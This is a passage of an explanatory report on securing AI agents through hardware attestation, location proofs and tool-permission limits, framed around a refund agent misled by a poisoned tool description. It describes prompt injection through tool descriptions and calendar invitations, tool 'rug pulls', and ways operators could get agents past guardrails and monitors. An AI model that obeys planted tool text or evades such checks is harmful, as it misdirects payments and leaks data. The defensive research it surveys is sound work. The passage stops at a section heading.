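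TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that a TRACE record links the hardware environment, the software that ran, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools that the agent used. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would govern TRACE.

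*TRACE v0.1*, the first version, puts all of this into a single Entity Attestation Token, which the recipient can check without contacting the issuer. The record can also link to an entry in a public log. This version works with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors and with NVIDIA's H100 GPU. More general GPU support is planned for the second version.

A common format would spare each tool provider from writing separate checks for each cloud and chip. OPAQUE's chief executive overstates what TRACE can do in saying that with it "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". Hardware can sign the list of tools that the agent used, but the harness has to write that list, and if the harness omits a call, the signed list will omit it too. In the refund case, a record could have accurately named the right software, the €200 limit and the three permitted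 tools while the money went to the wrong account.

### Proving one safeguard and keeping the rest private

Operators often want to keep their agent's instructions private, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what a measurement stands for. To get around this, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the operator prove only that the agent's answers passed through a particular public guardrail, a program that checks or blocks what an agent says and does.

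The operator places the guardrail in a small public program that handles everything going in and out of the agent, including tool calls if necessary. The trusted execution environment (TEE) measures this program and only then loads the private agent into it. For each request x and response r, the program computes Hash(x, r), and the TEE signs this value together with the program's measurement. The user can rebuild the public program, compare measurements and recompute the hash without seeing the agent's instructions. If both match, the program produced r in response to x.

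Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and connected it to the messaging service Telegram. They then tested whether a user's check would detect tampering. It detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the signed document in all 100 attempts, and a changed response in all 100 attempts.

Running inside the TEE made the agent's responses and the guardrail's checks 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Creating the signed document took about another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because Nitro Enclaves has to keep the whole guardrail program and its operating system in memory. Over a 30-day month, this comes to about $138 instead of $7.50, which is still small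 for an agent that pays out thousands of euros.

The proof has several limits, which Jin and colleagues state themselves:

- Guardrails make mistakes. One of the two they used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test.
- Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest operator can study it and design an agent that gets past it.
- If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether. They suggest admitting only text instructions, with no executable code.
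- The user has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly.

In the experiments, the guardrail also sent queries to models on other companies' servers, so the proof covers the guardrail program but not those models.

The method suits simple, exact rules better. The retailer could have used a guardrail that compares the account in each refund order with the account that paid for the coat. This would have blocked all 40 transfers, and the payment provider could have demanded proof that the guardrail ran for each one. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

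### What protection costs on current GPUs

Operators have sometimes avoided running large models in TEEs because they expected it to be slow. Asad and Grunseid tested this by running each job twice on the same machine with eight NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) GPUs, once with TEE protection and once without.

| Job | Loss of speed with protection |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1% |
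| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

The delay comes from encrypted communication, while the GPUs calculate as fast as before. Each instruction that the main processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In one experiment, producing the next piece of text required 181 instructions, and protection made that step take 2.4 times as long. When the software sent all 181 as one prepared package, the step was only 4% slower. Traffic between GPUs also needs encryption, so eight GPUs lose more speed than four, and training loses the most because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

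The low figures may not apply to every agent. Losses were also high for jobs in which the model reads a lot and writes little. The refund agent's job is similar, since it reads a long conversation and several tool results, then writes one short call. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed to start or attest a protected virtual machine, which would matter for an agent that starts many short-lived sub-agents. They work for Confidential.ai and tested one machine. NVIDIA has reported a similarly low loss, but it sells the GPUs.

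Jin and colleagues reported a larger slowdown, which is consistent with these results because their agent ran in a different kind of TEE without a GPU. They attribute the delay to encryption and to the relays that carry the agent's network traffic.

### The right program can still do the wrong thing

The main objection to attestation is that it identifies code without showing that the code behaves well. If the retailer had approved a program with a serious flaw, every report would have correctly confirmed that the flawed program was running. Asad and colleagues accept this and describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior".

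Attestation is more informative for ordinary software than for language models. A reviewer can learn a good deal about what a program will do by reading and testing its source code, then use attestation to confirm that this exact version is running. But no one can read a language model's weights and predict which instruction it will follow in a text it has not yet seen, so someone who knows exactly which model ran can infer much less about what it did next.

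Valid reports would still have been useful, because the retailer could have used them to show that nobody had replaced its harness. They would have directed the investigation towards the tools and prevented the retailer from blaming an intruder who did not exist.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, respond to the objection by attesting behaviour instead of code. Their system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared scientific supercomputers. It is designed for cases where an attacker has misled an agent with a valid login, for instance with instructions hidden in a data file. Each agent receives a signed profile of what its task requires: the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may start, how much data it may send and who it may share data with. A monitor in the operating system watches the agent's requests for files, connections and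 programs. Once a second it sends a signed summary to a verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how severe a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, block its access to files, or suspend or end the job.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12. It typically took half a second to detect an attack, and the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes by then. The verifier used less than 0.06% of the processor's time. In a separate test with 42 legitimate actions, AEGIS raised no false alarms, although 42 actions are too few to show how often it would raise them in daily use. None of the four other defences in the comparison detected more than two of the four kinds of attack.

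AEGIS would probably not have protected the retailer, because the refund agent contacted the payment provider at its usual address, used its permitted tools and stayed under €200. The connection was encrypted, so a monitor in the operating system would have seen the destination and the amount of data, but not the account number. A limit on refunds per hour might have stopped the agent early, but it might also have blocked legitimate refunds after a busy weekend. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the profile, and that a person should review profiles where the stakes are high.

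The half-second delay also matters more for payments than for scientific datasets. Stopping the theft of a dataset after a few hundred bytes prevents nearly all of the harm, because those bytes are a tiny part of the data. But a complete payment order can fit into a few hundred bytes, so the check on a payment has to come before the call.

Operators who attest behaviour still need to attest code. AEGIS relies on a trustworthy operating system, monitor and job scheduler, and an attacker with full control of the machine could falsify its summaries. An outside company receiving a summary would first want proof that the approved operating system and monitor were running, which attestation at start-up can provide.

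## How can anyone prove where the agent is running?

The retailer's contract requires the refund agent and its model to stay in EU data centres. An attestation report can't show that they did, because a processor would sign the same report in a guarded data centre in Frankfurt as in the retailer's storeroom.

People who ask where an agent runs may want to know any of three things:

- They may mean the machine. A verifier that receives one report from a processor and another from a GPU needs to know whether both sit in the same server. An investigator may need to know whether one machine or two sent a series of payment orders.
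- They may mean the data centre and the company that controls it. Anyone who entrusts confidential data to an agent has an interest in who could open the server's case.
- They may mean the legal territory. Regulators need to know this, and so do companies with a duty to keep data in a particular country or region.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. A machine's serial number doesn't show which building it is in, and the name of the company that owns the building doesn't show which country it is in, because the company may have buildings in a dozen countries. Even knowing the country may not settle which courts have power over the data, because a court in the company's home country may be able to demand data the company holds abroad.

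### What reports and internet addresses leave out

An attestation report or its certificates carry a number unique to the chip, so the manufacturer can confirm that it made the chip. But the report doesn't show who installed the server, and it stays the same if someone removes the server from its rack.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that this matters most to people who don't run the service. An operator knows where it rented its machines, but its customers reach the service only over the network and would receive an equally valid report from a server in the operator's own office.

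People often judge where an agent is running by the region named in the cloud company's console or by looking up the server's internet address. The region is an administrative label. An address lookup uses a database that links blocks of addresses to places, and it finds only the last computer that forwarded the traffic, so an operator could run the agent in one country and relay its traffic through another. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) call such signals "trivially spoofed" in *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*.

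A lookup can still catch an honest mistake, such as starting an agent in the wrong region. It is also convenient enough that Rezabek and colleagues place their own test machines in Canada "based on public IP".

### Attacks that make the building matter

Companies that make protected processors assume that nobody tampers with the hardware while it runs. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker who tampers with the hardware can read memory that the processor is supposed to protect. Both require physical access to the server, but the equipment costs less than $1,000, according to Rezabek and colleagues.

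On Intel servers, the attacker can also obtain the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge them (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. Sakurai, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, doesn't expect a full fix soon, arguing that it would require new memory encryption inside the processor.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, so it helps to know that the machine is in a data centre guarded against outsiders. An attacker could instead buy a server, steal its signing key at home and use the key to forge reports. But the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to one chip, so a verifier that accepts only chips on a known data centre's list would reject the reports. This works only if nobody attacked the centre's servers before they arrived, and if the data centre's owner removes a chip from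 the list when it sells the server.

One software attack is harder to deal with. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. Milan was AMD's first generation to support the kind of protected virtual machine that the retailer uses. The attacker needs full administrative control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware, but doesn't need physical access to the server. With the secret, the attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so the payment provider could no longer rely on its check that the firmware is recent enough.

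According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the first stage of the attack is a legacy problem that the company mitigated in 2021, and later firmware prevents it. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the second stage depends on the first. But Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can restore old firmware, and the forged report would then list the firmware as new. AMD's answer should therefore reassure people who control a server's firmware more than people who see only its reports.

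Location evidence does little against this attack, since an administrator could carry it out remotely even if the machine is in a well-guarded building. Knowing which company employs the administrators might help, but operators pay for trusted execution environments so that they don't have to trust the administrators. The certificates identify the processor family, so a cautious verifier can refuse Milan chips altogether.

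### Tying a report to a data centre

Intel can confirm that a chip is genuine, and a cloud company knows which machines are in its data centers. Rezabek and colleagues combine the two in a method called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). The verifier receives an attestation report that traces back to Intel, along with a statement about the machine's start-up signed by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the cloud company has certified.

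Collecting both statements doesn't prove that they describe the same machine. Suppose a dishonest operator wants to pass off a server in its storeroom as one of Google's. The storeroom server supplies a genuine Intel report. For the TPM statement, the operator forwards the request to a machine it rents from Google. Both signatures are valid and both statements contain the verifier's nonce, but they describe different machines. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" proxy attack.

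DCEA is designed to prevent it by making each statement refer to the other. When a customer rents a whole server, it works like this:

1. At start-up, the hardware measures the firmware, the hypervisor and the program that gives each virtual machine its own virtual TPM. The physical TPM records these measurements.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the recorded measurements match the approved software. The physical TPM signs the matching public key, which links it to the cloud company's certificate.
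3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own attestation report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both statements. It checks the signatures, the nonce and the certificates, and confirms that the key named in the Intel report is the one that signed the TPM statement.
5. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements. The Intel chip and the virtual TPM each record what the virtual machine loaded, so their records should agree. Because they group the values differently, software may first have to rebuild one set from the start-up log.

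If the storeroom server had loaded different software from the machine at Google, the measurements would not match. If someone had altered the hypervisor on the machine at Google, the virtual TPM's key would no longer work.

However, as Rezabek and colleagues stress, two machines that run identical software have identical measurements. An operator might run the same software on the rented machine and relay the TPM statements from there, and it seems that checking for matching measurements would not expose this. The verifier would also need to know that the Intel chip and the TPM belong to the same server. Both have unique identities, so the cloud company could publish which ones go together. Rezabek and colleagues offer a formal proof that accepted evidence must come from a single machine, but in outline the proof relies on a relayed statement causing a mismatch, so it would be unwise to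 leave out the identity check.

Most customers rent a virtual machine instead of a whole server. The verifier can make much the same comparison, but the cloud company then runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM and issues the certificates. The link between the two statements depends on the company doing so honestly, which Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker guarantee.

They built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five cloud companies they compared that fully supported both arrangements on Intel chips. They ran each operation 500 times, with these approximate averages:

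| Step | Virtual machine | Whole server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM statement | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| Intel report | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds (on a local server) |
| Comparison | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

Rezabek and colleagues give a total of about 0.6 seconds, which fits the steps for the virtual machine. The steps for a whole server add up to nearly 1.9 seconds, or about 1.3 if the machine prepares both statements at once. Any of these delays would be tolerable for the refund agent, which would run the procedure once per connection, not once per refund.

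The prototype works only with Intel chips. AMD's chips don't yet keep a comparable record of what a virtual machine loads after launch. Arm's design does, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no Arm hardware on the market that supports it.

The method also assumes that the cloud company is "disinterested", meaning it would lose more in reputation and future business by tampering with a customer's server than it could gain. This is plausible for coat refunds, but less so if the cloud company competes with its customer or a government orders it to open the machine. Rezabek and colleagues trust the company to guard its buildings and issue honest certificates, but in the whole-server arrangement they don't trust the software on the host. If their trust in the company is misplaced, the verifier has only the guarantees of ordinary attestation.

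DCEA can also provide some evidence about territory, because a virtual TPM's certificate often names the cloud region and the zone within it. This is better evidence than a label in a console because the company has signed it and tied it to a particular TPM. But a certificate that names Frankfurt is still only the company's claim that the server is there. If an operator doesn't want to reveal the region, the protected virtual machine can compare the two statements itself and report to the verifier only whether they matched.

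### When the owner vouches for the chip

A company can also sign a statement about each chip it owns. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a format for such statements, called endorsements, for Intel servers. Each endorsement links the identifier of one server platform to a named owner. Either the owner, a cloud company, or a server manager signs it, not Intel. A verifier compares the identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence. A match shows who claims to own the machine, but not where the machine is.

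All three authors work at Intel. Their draft, dated 23 July 2026, is not a standard, but Intel has released a first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers from its servers' records.

Endorsements can go out of date. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and they don't show whether they have since been revoked. If a cloud company sold a server after one year, the old endorsement could mislead a verifier about who owns it for another four years, unless the verifier learned of the sale some other way. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods.

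Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm chips. An organisation reads the chip's unique number from the manufacturer's evidence and puts it in a certificate signed with its own key. After the usual attestation, the verifier checks that the number in the report matches the one in the certificate. The organisation also publishes a list of withdrawn certificates, so when it sells a server or discovers an attack, it doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer to react.

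On a cloud machine with Intel's current protection, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% as long as ordinary verification. Every operation Sakurai timed took under 10 milliseconds, although the Arm tests used an emulator.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's key for cloud companies | AMD, which certifies a signing key for a registered cloud company | AMD chips only, and apparently not open to other organisations |
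| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, a cloud company or a manager of servers | Intel chips only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that sets up its own certificates | Worth only as much as that organisation's security and honesty |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Registration is costly and may require members to inspect the machine in person |

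Only the Proof of Cloud Alliance directly records a link between a chip and a physical place. The other schemes identify a responsible organisation, and the verifier has to infer that its machines are somewhere safe. Under TEE Anchor, the retailer could certify the server in its own storeroom. The certificate would be genuine, but the payment provider would still have to decide whether to trust the retailer.

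Sakurai objects that DCEA depends on TPMs, which are slower and have had security flaws of their own. Rezabek and colleagues object to ownership endorsements because a dishonest provider could run an altered hypervisor on a machine it owns. Both points are fair, but the approaches complement each other. DCEA checks the host's software, at least on a whole server, and an ownership endorsement would help expose the twin machine, because the cloud company would never have endorsed the chip in the storeroom.

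### Signing the machine's coordinates

None of the methods so far measures where the machine is. The Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation profile (V-PEA) would add a location sensor and combine its reading with evidence about the software. Krishnan and five co-authors, who work at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle, Aryaka and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force as individuals. No group there has adopted it. The version of 13 June 2026 expires on 15 December unless they renew it, and its details may still change.

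In V-PEA, the relying party issues a nonce, and a satellite receiver or mobile modem attached to the machine supplies the machine's position. A small program on the machine then computes one hash over the position, the nonce, the time, its own software hash and the identities of the TPM and the sensor. (Krishnan and colleagues call this program an agent, but it is not an AI agent.) The TPM signs the result together with its start-up measurements. The verifier recomputes the hash, checks the signature and the software, and decides whether the position is inside the approved zone. Combining a location from one statement with software measurements from another would invalidate the signature.

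The machine can also prove that it is inside a zone without revealing its coordinates, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. The TPM signs a hash of the proof. Krishnan and colleagues consider this unnecessary for most servers in known data centres, and recommend it mainly for phones and other devices whose position would reveal where a person is. The program that checks the boundary needs an independent audit, because an error there would produce a valid proof of a false statement.

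The sensor is the greater difficulty, because a TPM signs whatever position it receives and an attacker with suitable radio equipment can imitate satellite signals. The European Galileo system now authenticates its navigation messages, which makes them harder to imitate. Krishnan and colleagues also suggest comparing several satellite systems and checking the position with a mobile network, so that an attacker would have to fake two independent channels.

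But a network operator can be mistaken, compromised or under pressure. Its signature in V-PEA also covers only the location data, not the nonce or the machine's key, so a machine that had moved could apparently reuse the operator's old statement as long as its own sensor still reported the old position.

Many servers will have no such sensor. For cloud machines, Krishnan and colleagues expect the location to come from the cloud company's own statement about its region, so the verifier must again trust the company. Their demonstration software can also read the location from a configuration file when it has no better source. This is useful for testing, but it would let an administrator enter any location.

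Even when coordinates are correct, someone must decide which jurisdiction they fall in before they can help answer a legal question. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who should maintain the map of jurisdictions, on what authority, and how to keep it up to date. They also cite a 2018 rule from India's central bank that requires companies running payment systems to store all the data only in India. Coordinates could show that a server is in Mumbai, but they couldn't rule out a copy of its data in Singapore.

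### Measuring distance by reply time

A verifier can limit how far away a machine is without trusting any sensor, because no signal travels faster than light. It sends a nonce, starts a clock and waits for a signed reply. If the machine is at distance d, the question and the answer together cover at least 2d. In a round-trip time t, a signal can cover at most c × t, where c is the speed of light. Therefore 2d ≤ c × t, which gives:

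distance ≤ c × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 5 milliseconds must come from within 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 kilometres of the verifier. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of that speed, so the real distance is usually much shorter. But the verifier should use the full speed of light to set a firm limit, since part of the route might be a faster radio link.

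A slow network or a busy machine can only make the responder seem further away than it is. A distant machine therefore can't appear nearby by adding delay, but a nearby machine may fail the test. Rezabek and colleagues criticise timing methods because network noise makes them inaccurate. Noise doesn't make the upper limit on distance wrong, although it may make it too large to be useful.

For the retailer's contract, 5 milliseconds would be too long, because a circle of 750 kilometres around a verifier in Frankfurt includes Zurich and London, both outside the EU. A reply within 1 millisecond would put the responder within 150 kilometres, and all the land in that circle belongs to EU countries. Several verifiers in different cities could narrow the area further, but each must be at its stated location.

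The time needed to sign also counts towards the measured delay. If a physical TPM takes 0.55 seconds to produce its statement, the distance limit would be more than 80,000 kilometres, about twice the Earth's circumference. The timed reply therefore has to be signed with a faster key, such as one that the attested program generates and includes in its report. The program can then sign in a fraction of a millisecond.

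The limit applies only to whoever holds that key. If the operator can copy the key to a small server in Frankfurt, that server can answer the timing test while the agent runs on another continent. Attestation can reduce this risk by showing that an approved program created the key and doesn't release it. Even then, the test locates only that program, and the model it calls may be far away. V-PEA leaves timing checks to later documents, and Krishnan and colleagues warn that such checks will be vulnerable to relays.

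Governments want location checks in AI chips mainly to detect smuggling. In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built an optional check but had not yet released it. The software would estimate a GPU's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with NVIDIA's servers, and would be available first on Blackwell chips. Such an estimate might show that a GPU had left the country its seller shipped it to, but it would provide no information about the rest of an agent.

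### One agent in several places

The refund agent runs in several places. Its harness runs on a machine that the retailer rents from a cloud company, and each request to the model goes to the model company, which may use another cloud company's servers. The order database, the address server and the payment service each run somewhere else. Evidence from the retailer's cloud company covers only the harness. The model company would have to provide its own evidence, and might have to do so repeatedly if it sends requests to whichever data centre has spare capacity.

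An agent's location can also change during a task, because some cloud systems move running virtual machines between servers. The verifier then needs new evidence, so under V-PEA such a move should trigger a fresh attestation.

In the refund case, the contract's location clause covers the agent and the model but none of the tools. With the right evidence, the retailer could show that the harness and the model stayed in the EU. The agent might still have sent forty customers' details to an address server on another continent without breaching that clause. Other rules on personal data might forbid the transfer, but the retailer would first have to know about it.

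Knowing where the machines were would not show who changed the tool description, because an agent in the correct Frankfurt data centre would have read the same sentence and paid the same account. But knowing which machine sent the orders would help with the two refunds missing from the retailer's log. All 40 orders arrived under the retailer's credentials, and a thief with a copy of those credentials could have sent two of them from another computer. If the payment provider had accepted orders only over connections that ended inside the attested machine, its records would rule that out, and the investigator would know to look for the fault in the retailer's log.

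## How can an agent be limited to an approved set of tools?

The refund agent called no tools outside its approved three, yet it sent €4,800 to the wrong account. An approved list therefore also needs limits on what the agent may do with each tool, and those limits must be enforced even when an outsider has misled the model.

### Where to enforce a limit

A rule that refunds go only to the account that paid for the order would have blocked all 40 transfers. The retailer could write it into the prompt, build it into the agent program, or enforce it at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The payment provider could also enforce it.

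If the rule is in the prompt, the model may also read instructions to break it in the customer's message, the tool descriptions or the tools' replies. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that a prompt can't enforce a limit. The model only proposes actions, so a separate component has to allow or refuse them. Training can make models better at ranking the operator's instructions above outside text, but an attacker whose trick works only a few times in a hundred can keep trying until a payment goes through.

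The agent program, or harness, sends the tool calls, so it can refuse any that break a rule. It also has the most context, because it holds the customer's request and the results of earlier calls. However, anyone who can change the program can remove the rule, and a sub-agent with its own connection to the payment service would bypass it.

A gateway still restricts which tools can be used if an intruder replaces the agent program, as long as there is no other route to the tools. The retailer could block other routes by storing the payment password only in the gateway. The message headers don't contain the account number, so to apply the retailer's rule, the gateway would have to open each message and look up which account had paid.

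The payment provider already knows which account paid, and nobody at the retailer can switch off its check. But the provider can't tell whether the customer returned the coat.

| Where the rule is | Who could bypass it | Who could prove that it was in force |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone whose text reaches the model | Nobody; the retailer can prove what the prompt said, but not that the model obeyed it |
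| Agent program | Staff or intruders who can change the program; sub-agents with their own connections | The retailer, if an attestation report covers the program and its rules |
| Gateway | Its administrators; anyone with another route to the tools | Whoever runs the gateway, more convincingly if that is an outside company |
| Tool provider | The provider's own staff | The provider, for calls to its own tool |

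Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for checks instead of four, but find the same trade-off. Checks close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to avoid than checks close to the tool. In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside email address. The agent program can detect that the user asked only for a summary and that the instruction to send an email came from the invitation. A gateway at the email service detects only a valid login and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. But if a sub-agent contacts the email service directly, only the service can stop it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

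Many tool providers don't check who is calling. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. Some of these servers may not need it, since a weather look-up can safely be open to everyone, and others may identify callers another way. But Padilla also counted 687 tools that let callers run commands on the server without any access control.

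MCP makes OAuth optional. Its designers originally wanted to connect a desktop application to local files and simple tools, and added authentication later (Olvera, 2025, *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*).

### Four limits on one refund

An agent should take an action only if the user, the agent's own limits, the task and the tool all permit it. In the notation of sets:

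allowed actions = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ P

Here U is what the user may ask for, A is what the operator lets the agent do, T is what the task requires, and P is what the tool provider accepts. The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it belongs to all four sets, so broadening one set can't allow an action that another excludes.

Suppose a customer returns a €120 coat, and the payment provider now caps each refund by an agent at €100. The table shows what happens to two requests: a full refund to the customer, and a partial refund to an account number supplied by the address tool.

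| Limit | What it permits | €120 to the customer | €80 to the other account |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Refunds on the customer's own orders | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Refunds below €200 | Yes | Yes |
| Task | One refund for this coat, to the account that paid | Yes | No |
| Tool | Refunds of up to €100, to any account | No | Yes |

Each request passes three tests and fails the fourth, so the agent can make neither payment. It could pay the customer €100 or less, or ask a person to approve the full €120. It couldn't get around the cap by paying €60 twice, because the task permits only one refund. To enforce that limit, the checking software has to keep a record of the first payment.

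The task is the hardest of the four to turn into a rule. Ordinary software permissions can allow a program to send email, but they don't specify which report it may send or to whom. Surapani and colleagues found no widely accepted way to express a task so that a tool provider can check it. The retailer's task is easy to express because its software can take the amount and the account from the order without involving the model. But for a request such as "sort out my travel", someone has to decide which bookings and payments are included. If this is left to the model, an attacker who has misled it may also be able to widen the limit.

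### Approving tools and their arguments

The simplest approved list names the permitted tools and blocks everything else. It should identify each tool by its server as well as its name, because different providers often choose the same name. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, found a tool called "search" on 32 of them. A list that approved "search" without naming the server could allow the tool from any of those 32 servers.

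The list should also limit the arguments, the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool. The retailer's agent needed the payment tool to pay refunds, so the rule on account numbers limits one of the tool's arguments instead of removing the tool. Similarly, an email tool could allow drafts but not sending, or allow messages only to colleagues.

A check on the recipient would still miss an email that goes to the right colleague but contains another customer's data. Argument limits work best when software can compare a value with a trusted record, as it can with the retailer's account numbers.

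### Hidden instructions and later changes

MCP tools have two well-known weaknesses. The model reads each tool's description to learn how to use the tool, so whoever writes the description can slip in other instructions. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The provider can also change a tool after the operator has approved it. When the change is malicious, researchers call it a rug pull. The address tool in the refund case had both problems.

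It is hard to say how common hidden instructions are. *AgentBound* (2025) points out that the often-repeated figure of 5% of MCP servers having poisoned tools comes from a scan of only 73 servers, so it represents about four of them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested the same scanner, mcp-scan, on 120 malicious servers built for the study, covering 12 kinds of attack, and it detected only four.

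A larger study, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), searched the public registry mcp.so and identified six cases among its suspicious tool descriptions. One description included an instruction for the model to call a tool named `mark_email_as_handled` after finishing its current task. That might be an attempt to hide an email from its owner or a clumsy reminder. The study also flagged 377 servers in the registry for vulnerabilities, and a manual check of 41 of them confirmed vulnerabilities in 37. Ordinary software flaws seem to be more common in that registry than hidden instructions.

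Changes are much more common, and most are probably innocent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Operators may not be told about these changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool's definition still matches the approved one. Only 226 of the servers in Microsoft's survey declared that their tool lists might change, although any server can change its list at any time.

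### How a stored hash would have stopped the refunds

The retailer could have closed this gap in its own harness:

1. When the manager approves a tool, the harness hashes its server address, name, description and argument format. It stores the hash where the tool provider can't change it.
2. Each time the harness fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hash before the model sees the new text.
3. If the two hashes match, the tool stays available. If they differ, the harness withholds the tool and asks the manager to review the change.

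In the refund case, the new sentence in the address tool's description would have changed the hash, so the model would never have read the sentence and the agent could not have called the tool. Forty customers might have waited a day for their refunds, but no money would have gone to the stranger's account.

The harness would have reacted the same way to a corrected spelling mistake. It must also prepare the text identically each time, or it will report changes that never happened. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a related system in which one program removed extra spaces before hashing descriptions and another did not, which produced 34 false alarms among 781 entries.

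The first approval can still be a mistake. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, notes that people approve tools based on descriptions that may be misleading. If the manager had missed an instruction planted before the review, the hash check would have kept accepting it.

A signature helps show who made a change. It would have exposed a change by an intruder who lacked the address firm's private key, but not one by the firm's own director. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) makes the same point about a tool's code, where the publisher's signature covers a hidden routine or a compromised component along with the rest. A valid signature could still help the retailer establish who should repay the money.

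Neither check detects a tool that keeps its description but behaves differently. The address firm could have left its description alone and put the instruction in its replies, where the model would also have read it. *ProbeID* (2026) tests a tool's behaviour by sending it fixed inputs and comparing the answers with earlier ones. In a long-running test on 16 servers, seven tools began answering differently, although every server still reported the same version number. Some differences are harmless, such as a weather tool giving a new temperature each day.

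ProbeID's check also reduced corrupted calls when researchers deliberately changed tools after approval, from 93 in 1,476 (6.3%) to 20 in 1,159 (1.7%) across 16 benchmark tasks. The check is weak when it has few answers to compare. When the researchers applied its rule to the seven tools from the longer test, it accepted four of the changed tools, and it had recorded only one test input for three of those.

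### Registries and Secure MCP

A registry is a catalogue of tools and the organisations that run them. An operator could rely on a registry's checks instead of reviewing every tool, but those checks go out of date. Bharti followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, during which it listed 19,099 different servers. Within 30 days, the registry description had changed for 3.3% of servers, and some part of the entry had changed for 11.9%.

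Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had changed theirs before. About half of all description changes came from newly listed servers, which had no history to go by. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and the whole catalogue at regular intervals.

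These figures cover only the registry's summaries, which are at most 100 characters long. The model reads a different text, sent directly by the tool server. A registry that monitored only its summaries would have missed the new sentence in the refund case.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system called Secure MCP. Every user, agent and tool server would receive a 32-character identity code from a central registry, and unregistered components could not take part. The agent and the tool server would verify each other's identity before working together. Each call would then include the identity of the caller and of whoever it is acting for, the sensitivity of the data and the risk of the task.

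A policy engine, a program that applies the organisation's rules, would allow the call, refuse it or allow it with conditions. For example, if an analyst's agent requests North American sales figures for one quarter, the engine allows the call only if the tool returns totals and removes personal details. It also limits the query to 5,000 rows and five seconds. For a refund, the engine could require the money to go back to the account that paid.

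Hou and colleagues say the registry's version history would prevent undetected malicious updates. That would work in the refund case only if the address firm reported its new description or someone compared the live text with the registered version. The researchers illustrate the design with a worked example but have not measured how well it stops attacks. The design would give the registry's operator a lot of power, since a mistaken approval would affect everyone who relied on it.

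### When permitted tools do harm together

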